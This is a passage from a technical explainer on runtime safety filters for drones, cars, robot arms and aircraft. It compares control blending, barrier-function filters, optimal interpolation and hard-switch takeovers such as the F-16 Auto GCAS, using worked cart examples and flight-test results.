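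They solved this problem by changing the backup. If the backup only stopped the drone at the fence, the margin would stay near zero and the backup would keep almost all control, so the pilot could hardly move the drone, even away from the fence. The new backup stops the drone and also pushes it away from the fence if it is too close, so the margin grows and the pilot regains control. In the paper's formula, λ is the pilot's share of control, the opposite of the convention used here.

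They also adjusted the weight for speed. With a fixed β, a setting that starts braking early enough at 100 km/h would also restrain a drone that is moving slowly near the fence. They therefore divide the margin by the speed towards the fence:

λ = exp(−βm/v).

On the cart, m/v is a time, so β has units of 1/s. If β is 4/s, a margin of 2 m gives the backup a 14% share at 4 m/s and practically none at 0.5 m/s.

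The program ran 400 times a second and took about 350 microseconds each time, or 14% of the time available. In one test, the pilot flew the drone toward the fence at up to 104 km/h and tried to push through it. The drone began to brake 15 m from the fence and stopped 1.7 m short. In another test, with the drone 70 m up, the pilot sent no commands, to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h and stopped 1.8 m above the ground. In four more flights, the drone met a boundary two to four times per flight without crossing it, and the pilot always kept some control.

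Singletary and colleagues also compared blending with a backup barrier filter on a simulated inverted pendulum. The two methods restrained the pendulum similarly, but blending was about ten times faster to compute. When both were tuned to allow a quick approach to the boundary, only the barrier filter oscillated there. Van Wijk and colleagues later found the reverse on the cart, where the blended controller oscillated at the wall.

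The same group soon extended the method to two drones in *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022). They point out that the earlier version could be too cautious along the boundary and that two drones could block each other. They let the backup perform a manoeuvre before stopping the machine. In their example, a heavy truck behind lighter cars must keep a long distance if its only backup is to brake. It can follow much more closely if it can change lanes before braking, provided the next lane is free.

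Adding a manoeuvre never makes the recoverable set smaller, because the backup can skip the manoeuvre and stop at once. One manoeuvre, "carry on", continues the pilot's current command for a short time, which helps a skilled pilot fly along a boundary. Another, "evade", moves the drone aside before it stops. In a flight test, two small drones each computed their own blend 100 times a second on a microcontroller. Each drone needs the other's position and velocity and which manoeuvre it would use, because an escape that is safe against one manoeuvre may lead to a collision if the other drone uses a different one.

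By 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* had extended the use of the exponential weight from small drones to a modified F-16 with a human pilot. A person supplied the nominal commands in all of these flights, but the formula works the same way for a learned policy.

### AutoSafe: learning how late to intervene

The best β varies with the machine and its task. In AutoSafe, Cao and colleagues let a neural network choose the steepness of the weight instead. They first normalize the margin so that m is 1 in a clearly safe state and 0 at the boundary, then use

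λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1).

The number p is the *sharpness*. For any positive p, λ is exactly 0 at a normalized margin of 1 and 1 at a margin of 0. A higher p delays the takeover. At a margin of 0.5, λ is 0.38 if p is 1 and 0.18 if p is 3.

| Normalized margin | λ for p = 1 | λ for p = 3 | λ for p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.002 |
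| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

The network predicts a value of p between 1 and 25 from the machine's state, and learns it together with the nominal policy. It can learn p because the blended command changes smoothly with p, so the training program can calculate whether a slightly higher or lower value would have increased the reward. When Cao and colleagues gave a pole-balancing cart a target farther from the backup's target, the learned p rose and the backup's share fell.

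The general shape of the weight comes from a calculation about risk. During training, the nominal policy chooses its commands partly at random, so the margin that a command would produce is random too. Suppose this margin, measured above the threshold, averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the chance of falling below the threshold may be at most 5%. For a normal distribution, the average must then be at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero. Here it falls short by 0.23:

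0.1 − 1.64 × 0.2 = −0.23.

If the backup's command would produce a margin of 0.4, and the margin changes in a straight line between the two commands, the smallest sufficient weight is the shortfall divided by the total improvement available:

λ = 0.23 / (0.4 + 0.23) = 0.36.

The weight must therefore rise when the average margin falls, the nominal policy becomes more erratic, or the tolerated risk is lower. Cao and colleagues do not run this calculation on the machine, because estimating the standard deviation during training can be unreliable. They keep only its qualitative features: λ rises as the margin falls, reaches 1 at the boundary, and has an adjustable steepness. The 5% guarantee does not carry over to AutoSafe's formula.

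### Why AutoSafe keeps a hard override

AutoSafe also has an ordinary hard switch. When the monitor detects that the margin has reached the threshold, AutoSafe sets λ to 1 and executes only the backup's command. If the monitor can evaluate individual commands, AutoSafe also does this when the proposed command would be unsafe, even if the current state is safe.

The formula already gives a λ of 1 at the boundary, but a real machine can cross the boundary between two updates or when a gust pushes it, and the formula then gives values above 1. At a normalized margin of −0.1 and a p of 3, for example, λ would be 1.37 and the cart's command would be −1.74 m/s², which its brakes cannot deliver. The override limits λ to 1, so the machine executes the command for which engineers have a proof.

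Another reason for the override is that training adjusts the sharpness, p, to increase the reward, not to preserve safety. At a p of 25, the backup has only 8% of the control when a tenth of the margin is left. Almost the whole takeover then happens in that last tenth, which is nearly a hard switch, and a fast machine could pass through that region between two control updates. With the override, the proof doesn't depend on which p the network has learned, though it still depends on triggering the backup early enough.

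### Blending among several vehicles

A safety filter for a group of vehicles can also divide control by vehicle, so that some follow the nominal policy while others follow the backup. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues call this command blending in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, although no vehicle executes an average of two commands.

In Black-Box Simplex, the monitor checks the backup's plans instead of relying on a proven backup. Each new plan is one nominal command followed by the backup's commands. If a new plan fails the check, the machine continues with the last plan that passed.

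The original version, which Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe, makes this decision for the whole group. If two robots out of 12 are about to collide, all 12 return to the stored plan. Command blending looks for a smaller change:

1. The monitor checks the new plan for all vehicles together.
2. If the check fails, the monitor picks one vehicle, usually one involved in a predicted collision, and replaces its part of the plan with its part of the stored plan.
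3. It checks the mixed plan again.
4. If this check fails too, the monitor picks another vehicle and repeats the process until a plan passes.

The process always ends, because in the worst case every vehicle returns to the stored plan, which the monitor has already checked. The safety argument is therefore the same as for a single machine, and it doesn't require a convex set of commands or a continuous policy. The extra checks take time, but if time runs out, the whole group can follow the stored plan.

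Sheikhi and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that start evenly spaced around a circle and must each reach the opposite side, so their paths all cross near the middle. The backup drives the robots out of the circle. Each figure in the table is the share of robots at or near their target after 200 time steps, averaged over 20 runs.

| Robots | Whole group switches | Command blending |
|---|---|---|
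| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Without command blending, large groups of robots got stuck in a loop. The backup drove them all outwards, the nominal policy briefly regained control and brought them back, and the next predicted collision triggered the backup again. With command blending, only some robots had to give way while the rest continued, which was enough to break the loop.

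A central controller planned for all the robots at once, so the monitor could check every combination in one place. Vehicles that plan separately would first have to exchange their plans. Sheikhi and colleagues also warn against blending commands for tasks that either all the vehicles or none of them should complete.

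## Where does blending fail, and what can repair it?

Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle that extends one metre to either side of its path. The nominal policy plans to pass two metres to the left of the obstacle's centre, and the backup policy two metres to the right. Both plans are safe, but if the car follows their average, it drives straight into the obstacle. If the backup policy has weight λ, the blended path passes 2 × (1 − 2λ) metres to the left of the centre, so the car crashes at every weight between 0.25 and 0.75.

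### The unsafe average

This argument comes from research on *shared control*, in which a person and a program steer the same machine. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes an operator who steers safely past some obstacles on one side while the program's best route is on the other. If the two have similar weights, averaging their routes gives an unsafe path. If the program has most of the weight, it overrides the operator's safe choice, and if the operator has most of it, the program doesn't help. The program could have helped by switching to a slightly worse route close to the operator's, but averaging uses only one plan from each side.

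Trautman proposes choosing the most probable combination of plans instead. Suppose the program rates its right-hand route at 0.6 and its left-hand route at 0.4, and the operator is steering left. If agreement with the operator scores 0.01 for the right route and 0.9 for the left, the products are 0.006 and 0.36, so the machine goes left. He proves that this method reduces to averaging when each side has only one plausible plan, and that averaging is in general not optimal otherwise. The proof relies on a probability model of the operator, the machine and its surroundings, which engineers can only approximate, though the danger of averaging two swerves does not depend on that model. The paper contains no experiments.

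A safeguard that ignores unsafe operator commands can fail when the operator has information that the robot's model lacks. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A robot is heading for a service elevator behind a crowd. The operator hears that the crowd's elevator is arriving and steers straight ahead, because the way will soon be clear. The safeguard predicts a collision, rejects the command, and sends the robot to the edge of the hallway, where the moving crowd traps it. A safety monitor has the same limitation, since it can evaluate a command only against its own model.

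Fan and Kennedy (2025), in *Diffusion-SAFE*, measured the effect of averaging in a simulated racing game by comparing four ways of transferring control from a human driver to a learned copilot. The copilot took over when a program predicted that the driver would probably leave the track or hit something.

| Handover method | Stayed safe | Collided | Left the track | Average change in command per step |
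|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with the human's share falling over time | 76% | 16% | 8% | 0.23 |
| Hard switch | 89% | 6% | 5% | 0.52 |
| Partial diffusion without safety guidance | 84% | 10% | 6% | 0.09 |
| Partial diffusion with safety guidance | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0.08 |

Averaging was smoother than a hard switch but had more than twice as many collisions. *Partial diffusion*, the paper's own method, blends plans instead of commands. It adds random noise to the human's predicted plan, and a network trained on expert driving then removes the noise step by step. A little noise keeps the result close to the human's plan, while the maximum amount leaves only the copilot's. Because the network has learned complete manoeuvres, it tends to produce a swerve to one side instead of the average of two swerves. At each step, safety guidance nudges the plan away from obstacles and track edges.

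On a real miniature race car, the full method kept 87% of handovers safe. Many of the failures came from late warnings on sharp turns. The method has no safety proof, and it needs a map of the track.

### Which weights lose the guarantee

The safety theorem for blending still holds, because the theorem requires the backup to have full control when the margin reaches zero. In the example with the two swerves, the margin measures how much room the car would have if it began the backup's swerve now. An even average keeps the car pointed at the obstacle, so the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1 and the car swerves right. The average is dangerous only if the car follows it all the way, which the margin-based weight prevents, although the swerve may be late and sharp.

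Many shared-control systems choose the weight in other ways:

- **A constant.** *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) gives the operator and an obstacle-avoidance program half the control each, a value chosen heuristically. With this weight, the cart's two commands would cancel, and it would hit the wall at its initial 4 m/s.
- **Time.** Fan and Kennedy's averaging method reduces the human's share on a schedule, however close the car is to an obstacle. Its collisions are therefore evidence against this kind of weight, not against blending by safety margin.
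- **Agreement.** *SAPS* (2026), which combines a human operator with a robot policy trained on images and language, tests a weight that depends on whether the two commands point in similar directions.

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) also uses agreement to set the blend, for a robot arm. The program has less influence when its target position is far from the operator's. This is sensible if the aim is to respect what the operator wants, but a safety monitor should do nearly the opposite. When the learned controller accelerates the cart towards the wall and the backup would brake, they disagree completely, and the backup should have the most control.

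A weight that depends on the margin can also fail if it never reaches 1. Suppose an engineer caps the backup's share at 90% so the nominal policy always keeps some control. The cart can then brake at no more than 0.8 m/s². If it is moving at 4 m/s with no margin left, it hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s. A weight that a network learns only from task rewards may have the same flaw.

Delays break the guarantee even when the formula is right. With β at 1 per metre and ten updates a second, the cart stops just before the wall when there is no delay. But if its motor responds 0.2 seconds late and the cart accelerates fully until the first blended command takes effect, the margin is −0.37 m after 0.3 seconds, and the cart hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s.

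### Why the cart oscillates

Even with a correct weight and prompt updates, the cart doesn't come to rest at the wall. Its blended command is

command = 1 − 2 × exp(−βm),

which is zero when exp(−βm) is one half, so at a margin of ln 2/β. For a cart at rest, the margin is its distance from the wall. If β is 1, the balance point is therefore 0.69 m from the wall.

Near this point, the command accelerates the cart back towards it at about β times the cart's displacement. If β is 1 and the cart is 10 cm too far from the wall, the command is about 0.1 m/s² towards the wall. A spring pulls a mass in the same way, so the cart swings back and forth once every 2π/√β seconds, or 6.3 seconds if β is 1.

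The cart's swings die out slowly because they have almost no damping. Neither policy's command depends on speed, and speed affects the blending weight only through the braking distance v²/2, which is tiny at low speeds and counts only while the cart approaches the wall. For small swings, each cycle reduces the amplitude by a fraction of about ⅔ × β × amplitude. With β at 1, a 10 cm swing shrinks by about 7% per cycle and a 1 cm swing by about 0.7%.

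With continuous updates, the cart from the usual example first stops almost exactly at the wall. It then rolls back and forth, reversing first at 1.59 m, then at 0.23 m, 1.24 m and 0.34 m. It takes about 150 swings, or a quarter of an hour, to come within a centimetre of the balance point.

With ten updates a second, the cart never settles and ends up swinging between about 0.48 and 0.94 m from the wall. Each command is based on a slightly old position, which adds a little energy to every swing. At 400 updates a second, the permanent swing is only about 6 mm to either side.

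A larger β moves the balance point closer to the wall and speeds up the swings. At β = 25, the balance point is 2.8 cm from the wall and each swing takes 1.3 seconds.

Van Wijk and colleagues attribute the oscillation in their simulation of the same cart to the conflict between the two policies. According to the calculation, the conflict produces lasting swings because nothing damps them.

This probably also explains why blending didn't oscillate in Singletary and colleagues' earlier comparison on an inverted pendulum. Their backup was a stabilising feedback controller, so it also resisted motion. The cart's backup commands the same acceleration whether the cart is approaching the wall or rolling away from it. A backup that also slowed the retreat would damp the oscillation.

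Van Wijk and colleagues found a more troublesome oscillation in a simulated aircraft flying at 200 m/s. The nominal policy steered toward a point far beyond a boundary the aircraft was not allowed to cross, and the backup policy was a steady banked turn. The blended controller never crossed the boundary, but its weight swung between 0 and 1, and the aircraft rolled back and forth as it flew along the boundary.

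### Hovering short of the limit

A machine with enough friction settles where the nominal and backup commands balance, which may be far from the nominal policy's target. Singletary and colleagues describe a drone near a fence that stops when the pilot's command and the backup's reach a steady state.

The balance point depends on how hard each policy pushes. If the nominal policy pushes towards the wall with acceleration p and the backup pushes away with acceleration b, the two cancel when

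λ = p / (p + b).

For the usual cart, the balance point is 0.69 m from the wall, where λ is 0.5. If the nominal policy pushes half as hard, the balance point moves to 1.10 m from the wall, where λ is one third. A gentler nominal policy therefore stops the cart farther from the wall, although it is less dangerous.

The same happens to a policy that behaves perfectly. Suppose the nominal policy is designed to park the cart 20 cm from the wall. It commands an acceleration equal to the remaining distance in metres minus the speed in metres per second, so the cart slows down without intervention. With β at 1, the blended cart parks 89 cm from the wall, because the weight does not depend on whether the cart is already stopping safely.

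Raising β reduces this error, but the cart then needs faster updates. The alternative is to make the amount of intervention depend on how the nominal command would change the margin.

### The nearest safe command

A smallest-correction filter does this with a *control barrier function*, the rule introduced earlier that limits how fast the margin may shrink. The filter finds the command u that minimizes

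(u − nominal command)²

while the margin m falls no faster than α × m. The number α, called k earlier, sets how quickly the machine may approach its limit.

For a cart moving towards the wall, the condition is

−v(1 + u) ≥ −αm, or u ≤ αm/v − 1.

At a margin of 0.5 m and a speed of 1 m/s, with α at 1 per second, the command may be at most −0.5 m/s². The nominal policy outputs +1, so the filter sends −0.5. If the policy had output −0.7, the filter would have passed it through unchanged.

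As the cart slows, the permitted acceleration rises, and a cart at rest with some margin left can still accelerate. The policy with a parking target of 20 cm can therefore reach it. Under the policy that always accelerates towards the wall, the cart creeps closer more and more slowly, without swinging back.

The filter can intervene earlier than blending, depending on α. At the usual start, with a margin of 2 m and a speed of 4 m/s, the filter with α at 1 immediately requires braking at half force, whereas blending with β at 1 still lets the cart accelerate at 0.73 m/s². With α at 4 or more, the filter leaves the nominal command unchanged at that point.

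With several controls, the filter has to solve a *quadratic program*, which minimizes a squared distance within linear limits. The program may have no solution if the engineers choose the wrong margin. Suppose they use the cart's distance from the wall and ignore its braking distance. If the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, an α of 1 allows only 1 m/s. No acceleration can change the speed instantly, so no command satisfies the rule.

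With the correct margin, full braking always satisfies the condition, because αm/v − 1 is never below −1. *Backup barrier functions* apply the condition along the backup's simulated path, which extends the idea to machines without a formula for the margin. Van Wijk and colleagues show that for suitable settings the program always has a solution, because the backup's command satisfies every condition.

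This also addresses the problem that the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. The barrier condition requires only that the backup's escape remain possible. For most machine models, the condition is linear in the command, so the average of two permitted commands is also permitted. But the filter may block a safe route on the other side of the obstacle because taking it would make the backup's escape impossible.

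Wind or an inaccurate motor makes the simulated path uncertain. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, compute a box that contains every state the machine could reach under the backup. They split the equations of motion into parts that increase and parts that decrease with each variable, which lets them find the box by simulating only two opposite corners. If wind could change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s² in either direction, the cart might brake at only 0.9 m/s². From 4 m/s, it might then need 8.9 m to stop instead of 8 m, so its 2 m margin would shrink to 1.1 m.

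### Filtering the average afterwards

Guler and colleagues keep blending for assistance and add a barrier filter, BarrierIK, after it. The operator and the program each supply a position for the hand of a seven-jointed robot arm, and the system averages the two. BarrierIK then finds joint angles that place the hand close to the average position while satisfying a barrier condition on the distance to obstacles.

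BarrierIK was compared in simulation with a method that penalizes closeness to obstacles but lets the robot accept the penalty to follow its path more closely. Each method followed the same planned paths in 40 runs per task. BarrierIK reduced the average number of collisions from 19.3 to 16.8 in a scene with a narrow shelf, but increased it from 1.55 to 2.05 in a scene with moving obstacles. Contacts were shorter and shallower with BarrierIK in both scenes, but joint jerk was 15% higher at the shelf and 62% higher with moving obstacles.

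A barrier function is supposed to prevent all collisions. Guler and colleagues attribute those that remain to the filter working in discrete time steps and using linear approximations within each step. The filter also ignores how fast the obstacles are moving.

Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket. Without the filter, assistance from the program tended to increase collisions. Adding the filter reduced them, but participants had the fewest collisions with the filter and no assistance. The group was too small to support firm conclusions, but the results are consistent with the argument that averaging itself causes some of the danger.

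### Planning the correction

Predictive safety filters, described earlier, correct the nominal command without a barrier function. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) used one to keep a miniature race car on its track, both with a human driver and with a neural network trained to imitate driving.

Near the edge of the track, the executed command could fluctuate rapidly between the desired command and the filter's command. To reduce this, Tearle and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the command. They weighted it much less than closeness to the desired command, which limits the unwanted smoothing that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later criticized.

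### The smallest sufficient weight

Van Wijk and colleagues developed *optimal interpolation* as a compromise between blending and backup barrier functions. The executed command is still a weighted average of the nominal and backup commands, but the monitor calculates the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier condition instead of reading λ from a fixed curve.

Blending changes the cart's margin at the rate −2v(1 − λ), which must be at least −αm. The smallest sufficient weight is therefore

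λ = 1 − αm/(2v),

or 0 if this is negative. At a margin of 0.5 m and a speed of 1 m/s, with α at 1, λ is 0.75 and the command is −0.5 m/s², the same as with the smallest-correction filter. The methods always agree on this cart, because blends of +1 and −1 cover every command it can execute.

The formula also removes the oscillation. When the cart is at rest with some margin left, λ is 0, so the backup does not push it away from the wall. Ordinary blending with β at 1 would give the backup a 61% share when the cart is at rest half a metre from the wall, and the cart would start to roll back.

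For other machines, the monitor has a condition for each point along the backup's simulated path. It calculates the smallest weight that satisfies each condition and uses the largest of these weights. This requires only division and comparison, so the monitor doesn't need an optimization program that might fail to finish.

Optimal interpolation also needs less simulation than a backup barrier filter, because it computes only the changes that the nominal and backup commands would each make to the simulated path. For a machine with n state variables, it solves 3n equations instead of n + n², which is fewer when n is 3 or more.

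In the aircraft simulation, optimal interpolation and the backup barrier filter both let the aircraft fly along the boundary without the rolling that blending caused. Van Wijk and colleagues tested optimal interpolation only in simulation.

Like ordinary blending, it applies one weight to every part of the command, including the harmless parts. A separate weight for each control would fix this, but the simple formula would no longer work, and the monitor would again have to solve an optimization problem.

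### Correcting only at the boundary

The *smooth least-restrictive filter* of Borquez and colleagues does not change the nominal policy's commands until the margin reaches zero. It then considers only the commands that keep the margin at zero and executes the one closest to the nominal command. The ordinary least-restrictive filter would execute the backup's command at that point.

The two filters are identical on the cart but can differ on machines with several controls. Borquez and colleagues simulated a blimp that had separate commands for climbing and turning and had to reach a goal between spherical obstacles. The smooth filter used less control effort and produced less jerk than the ordinary one, but it took longer to compute because it had to solve an optimization problem whenever the blimp was at the boundary.

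Both filters let the blimp cut slightly into the obstacles. As in the rocket landing, the correction sometimes came late. For the blimp, this was partly because of the grid used to calculate the margin. Borquez and colleagues therefore set the threshold above zero in experiments with a wheeled robot.

They also tested a smallest-correction filter, which they call "smooth blending" although it does not average two commands. It limits how fast the margin may fall, with a parameter γ that plays the role of α. The filter kept the blimp clear of the obstacles throughout, but the route was winding and inefficient with γ at 0.75 and passed fairly close to the obstacles with γ at 4.

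Borquez and colleagues prove that this filter's optimization problem has a solution for every γ ≥ 0, provided the margin comes from a differentiable reachability value. Engineers can therefore adjust γ during operation without endangering safety. They recommend a high γ, which interferes little but still starts correcting before the last moment. Their second choice is the smooth least-restrictive filter, because it computes faster.

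The table compares the methods, using the eight-variable aircraft as the example for simulation work. The smooth least-restrictive filter needs no such simulation because engineers calculate its margin function in advance, but that calculation is difficult for a machine with eight variables.

| Method | Equations to simulate | Finding the command | Typical trouble near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
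| Blending | 8 | Average with a fixed formula for λ | Oscillation, or stopping short |
| Optimal interpolation | 24 | Largest of several calculated weights | One weight changes all controls |
| Backup barrier functions | 72 | Optimization in every cycle | Numerical errors |
| Smooth least-restrictive filter | None | Optimization at the boundary only | Slight violations if the correction is late |

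Singletary and colleagues attribute their barrier filter's oscillation on a pendulum to an optimization problem that became numerically unstable as the pendulum pressed against its limit.

### Resting in the wrong place

Smallest-correction filters can also stop a machine where the engineers don't want it to stop and the nominal policy alone wouldn't stop it. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal behind a wide obstacle with a flat front, and its nominal policy always drives straight towards the goal. When the robot reaches the obstacle, the filter removes the part of the command that points into it. The rest of the command moves the robot sideways along the front until it is directly opposite the goal. There, the whole command points into the obstacle, so the nearest safe command is to stand still.

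If something pushes the robot sideways, the nominal policy brings it back to the same place. With a round obstacle, the robot can also stop on the side directly opposite the goal, but a slight sideways push sends it around.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) show in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that combining a barrier function with a Lyapunov function for reaching the goal can create such resting points away from the goal, particularly at the edge of the unsafe region. They derive the conditions under which these points attract the machine from nearby, which can happen even with linear equations of motion and a single convex obstacle. They also propose an extended controller that avoids unwanted resting points on the boundary.

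*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) calculates where the resting points lie and how the controller's settings affect them. The paper's modified controller keeps the original safety guarantee and ensures that the machine converges to its goal if it starts close enough. It also removes all unwanted resting points inside the safe set and one type on the set's boundary. Another type can remain, so the machine may still stop at an obstacle and need a nominal policy that plans a way around it.

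## What have tests in aircraft, cars and insulin pumps shown?

In September 2024, a human pilot flying a modified F-16 over California repeatedly tried to break altitude limits and enter closed airspace while a blending filter resisted. Singletary and colleagues, who built the filter, published the results in 2026. To their knowledge, this was the first flight of a filter based on barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

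### A blended filter on a fighter jet

The aircraft was the X-62 VISTA, which the US Air Force uses to test new flight software. An AI system can fly it, but a human gave the nominal commands in every test that Singletary and colleagues report.

The filter used the exponential weight described earlier and adjusted two commands: the roll rate and the load factor, which is the force on the pilot in multiples of normal gravity (g). The backup policy was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction was shorter. Because this turns the aircraft away from a fence while holding its altitude, the same manoeuvre was used for fences, floors and ceilings.

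In a level turn with bank angle φ and speed V, the load factor is 1/cos φ and the turning radius is V²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the pilot feels 2 g and the turning radius is about 2.4 km. At 75 degrees, the load is 3.9 g and the radius is 1.1 km. The tests limited the load to 4 g, so at this speed the aircraft could not turn with a radius much smaller than 1.1 km without losing height.

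The pilot completed all 14 planned test points in five flights. The table describes the main types of test.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 ft | Tried to push through the ceiling, then the floor | Aircraft stayed within the limits but bounced gently near them |
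| Fence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it | Aircraft turned parallel to the fence and did not cross it |
| Fence and floor | Approached both at once in a shallow dive | Aircraft banked about 60 degrees and pulled up in time |
| Fence, floor and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Fence and floor held, with slight load overshoots |

The filter enforced the load limit without blending, by restricting load commands to between 0.2 g and 4 g. This would have been enough if the aircraft had behaved like the filter's model, in which the load moves towards the commanded value at a rate proportional to the remaining gap and never passes it. The real controls respond in a more complicated way, so the load briefly overshot. Singletary and colleagues suggest a tighter limit on the command or a better model.

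In the altitude test, the backup's share of control always stayed below 100%, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot lowered the nose to leave the ceiling, the backup's share quickly fell to zero. But near the floor, the aircraft bounced up and down for most of a minute while the pilot kept pushing against the limit. The blending weight fluctuated, much as it did in the aircraft simulation by van Wijk and colleagues.

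The designers could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limit or making its manoeuvre more forceful, but they wanted the pilot to keep adequate control there. They also found that the filter started acting rather far from the floor, which took control from the pilot earlier than necessary.

At the fence, the pilot kept much less control. The filter gradually raised the backup's share to close to 100%. For about 25 seconds at that level, the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards the closed airspace, but the aircraft hardly rolled.

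The filter also returned control to the pilot without a separate rule for doing so. In one of the combined tests, it banked the aircraft to 75 degrees along the fence and blocked the pilot's attempts to roll towards it. The pilot steered away and regained control, then rolled 75 degrees to the other side and turned hard towards the fence again. The filter intervened a second time just as the aircraft reached the altitude floor. The pilot pulled up hard, and the filter let the aircraft climb but limited the load command to 4 g.

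The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some test flights, and the filter neither controlled airspeed nor limited the steep attitudes that reduce it. A slower wing produces less of the lift that the backup needs for its level turn. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

The results are good evidence that blending can keep a real aircraft within several limits at once, even though the filter's model treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind. They are weaker evidence that blending is better than hard switching, because the team did not fly a hard-switching filter for comparison.

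### A late and complete takeover

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, leaves the pilot in full control until a crash is almost unavoidable. It then takes over completely, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

Collision avoidance comes last among the system's priorities because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they might switch off a system that interfered. The designers therefore set the threshold for a takeover by what pilots would consider a nuisance. A takeover is acceptable if the pilot has less than about 1.5 seconds left to start a recovery. At 600 mph, an aircraft covers about 400 metres in that time.

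The rescue of the unconscious student pilot in May 2016 shows how late the system acts. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, first ordered a recovery when the F-16 passed through 12,500 feet. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system took over at 9,000 feet, at about the time of the instructor's third call. The F-16 was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, so the system acted roughly four seconds after the instructor's first call.

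Blending would suit this task badly because it would interfere with deliberate low flying and leave an unconscious pilot with part of the control until the safety margin was gone. Defence Blog reports that Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot but has an override function. An override makes sense if the pilot may have information that the system lacks, but a filter could not guarantee safety if an untrusted learned controller could switch it off.

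Tests of the system up to autumn 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters. Even this strong record can't establish a very low failure rate. If the recoveries were independent, a system that failed once in 560 attempts on average would have about a 5% chance of recovering all 1,670 times.

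The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report on Israel's plan to install the system in its F-16s, gives a newer count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. Lockheed Martin helped to develop the system, so this is a manufacturer's count, not an official one.

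Such counts depend on what qualifies as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, whose version of the system enforces a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot:

- In December 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending towards the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot recovered without a takeover.
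- In June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled past the vertical and was diving at about 600 mph. The system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and completed the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground.
- In March 2021, a pilot looking for another aircraft during combat practice dived towards the Pacific at about 800 mph. The system took over at 4,520 feet, less than six seconds from the water at that speed and angle, and the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the surface.

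The Air Force Safety Center counts all three incidents as saves. Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaskan one, following an analysis by another office in the Department of Defense. The disagreement about the first is understandable because the software only warned the pilot. The reason for excluding the third is less clear, but Lockheed Martin lacked the recorded data it normally uses to analyse F-16 takeovers.

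The number of saves also leaves out needless takeovers and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from flying a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. If the 98% and 75% figures are right, the system could prevent almost three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

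The armed forces have been convinced enough by the system to put it on more aircraft. It was added to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types.

Garmin makes a takeover system for a slower emergency in civil aircraft. It can detect a loss of cabin pressure, then fly and land the aircraft. AIN's *emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency, on a twin turboprop that landed near Denver. The system engaged automatically because the cabin air had become too thin, which can make pilots lose consciousness, but both pilots were awake and wearing oxygen masks.

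The threshold was a poor indicator of whether the pilots could still fly, though it was reasonable for a system that cannot check this. The full takeover was still useful to the pilots. They did not strictly need it, but they chose to let the system finish the flight because they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft.

### Two filters for racing drivers

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared early, gentle intervention with late, complete intervention under the same conditions, which the aircraft tests do not do. The study tested 83 people in a car racing simulator. The researchers wanted to reduce *automation surprise*, which occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect.

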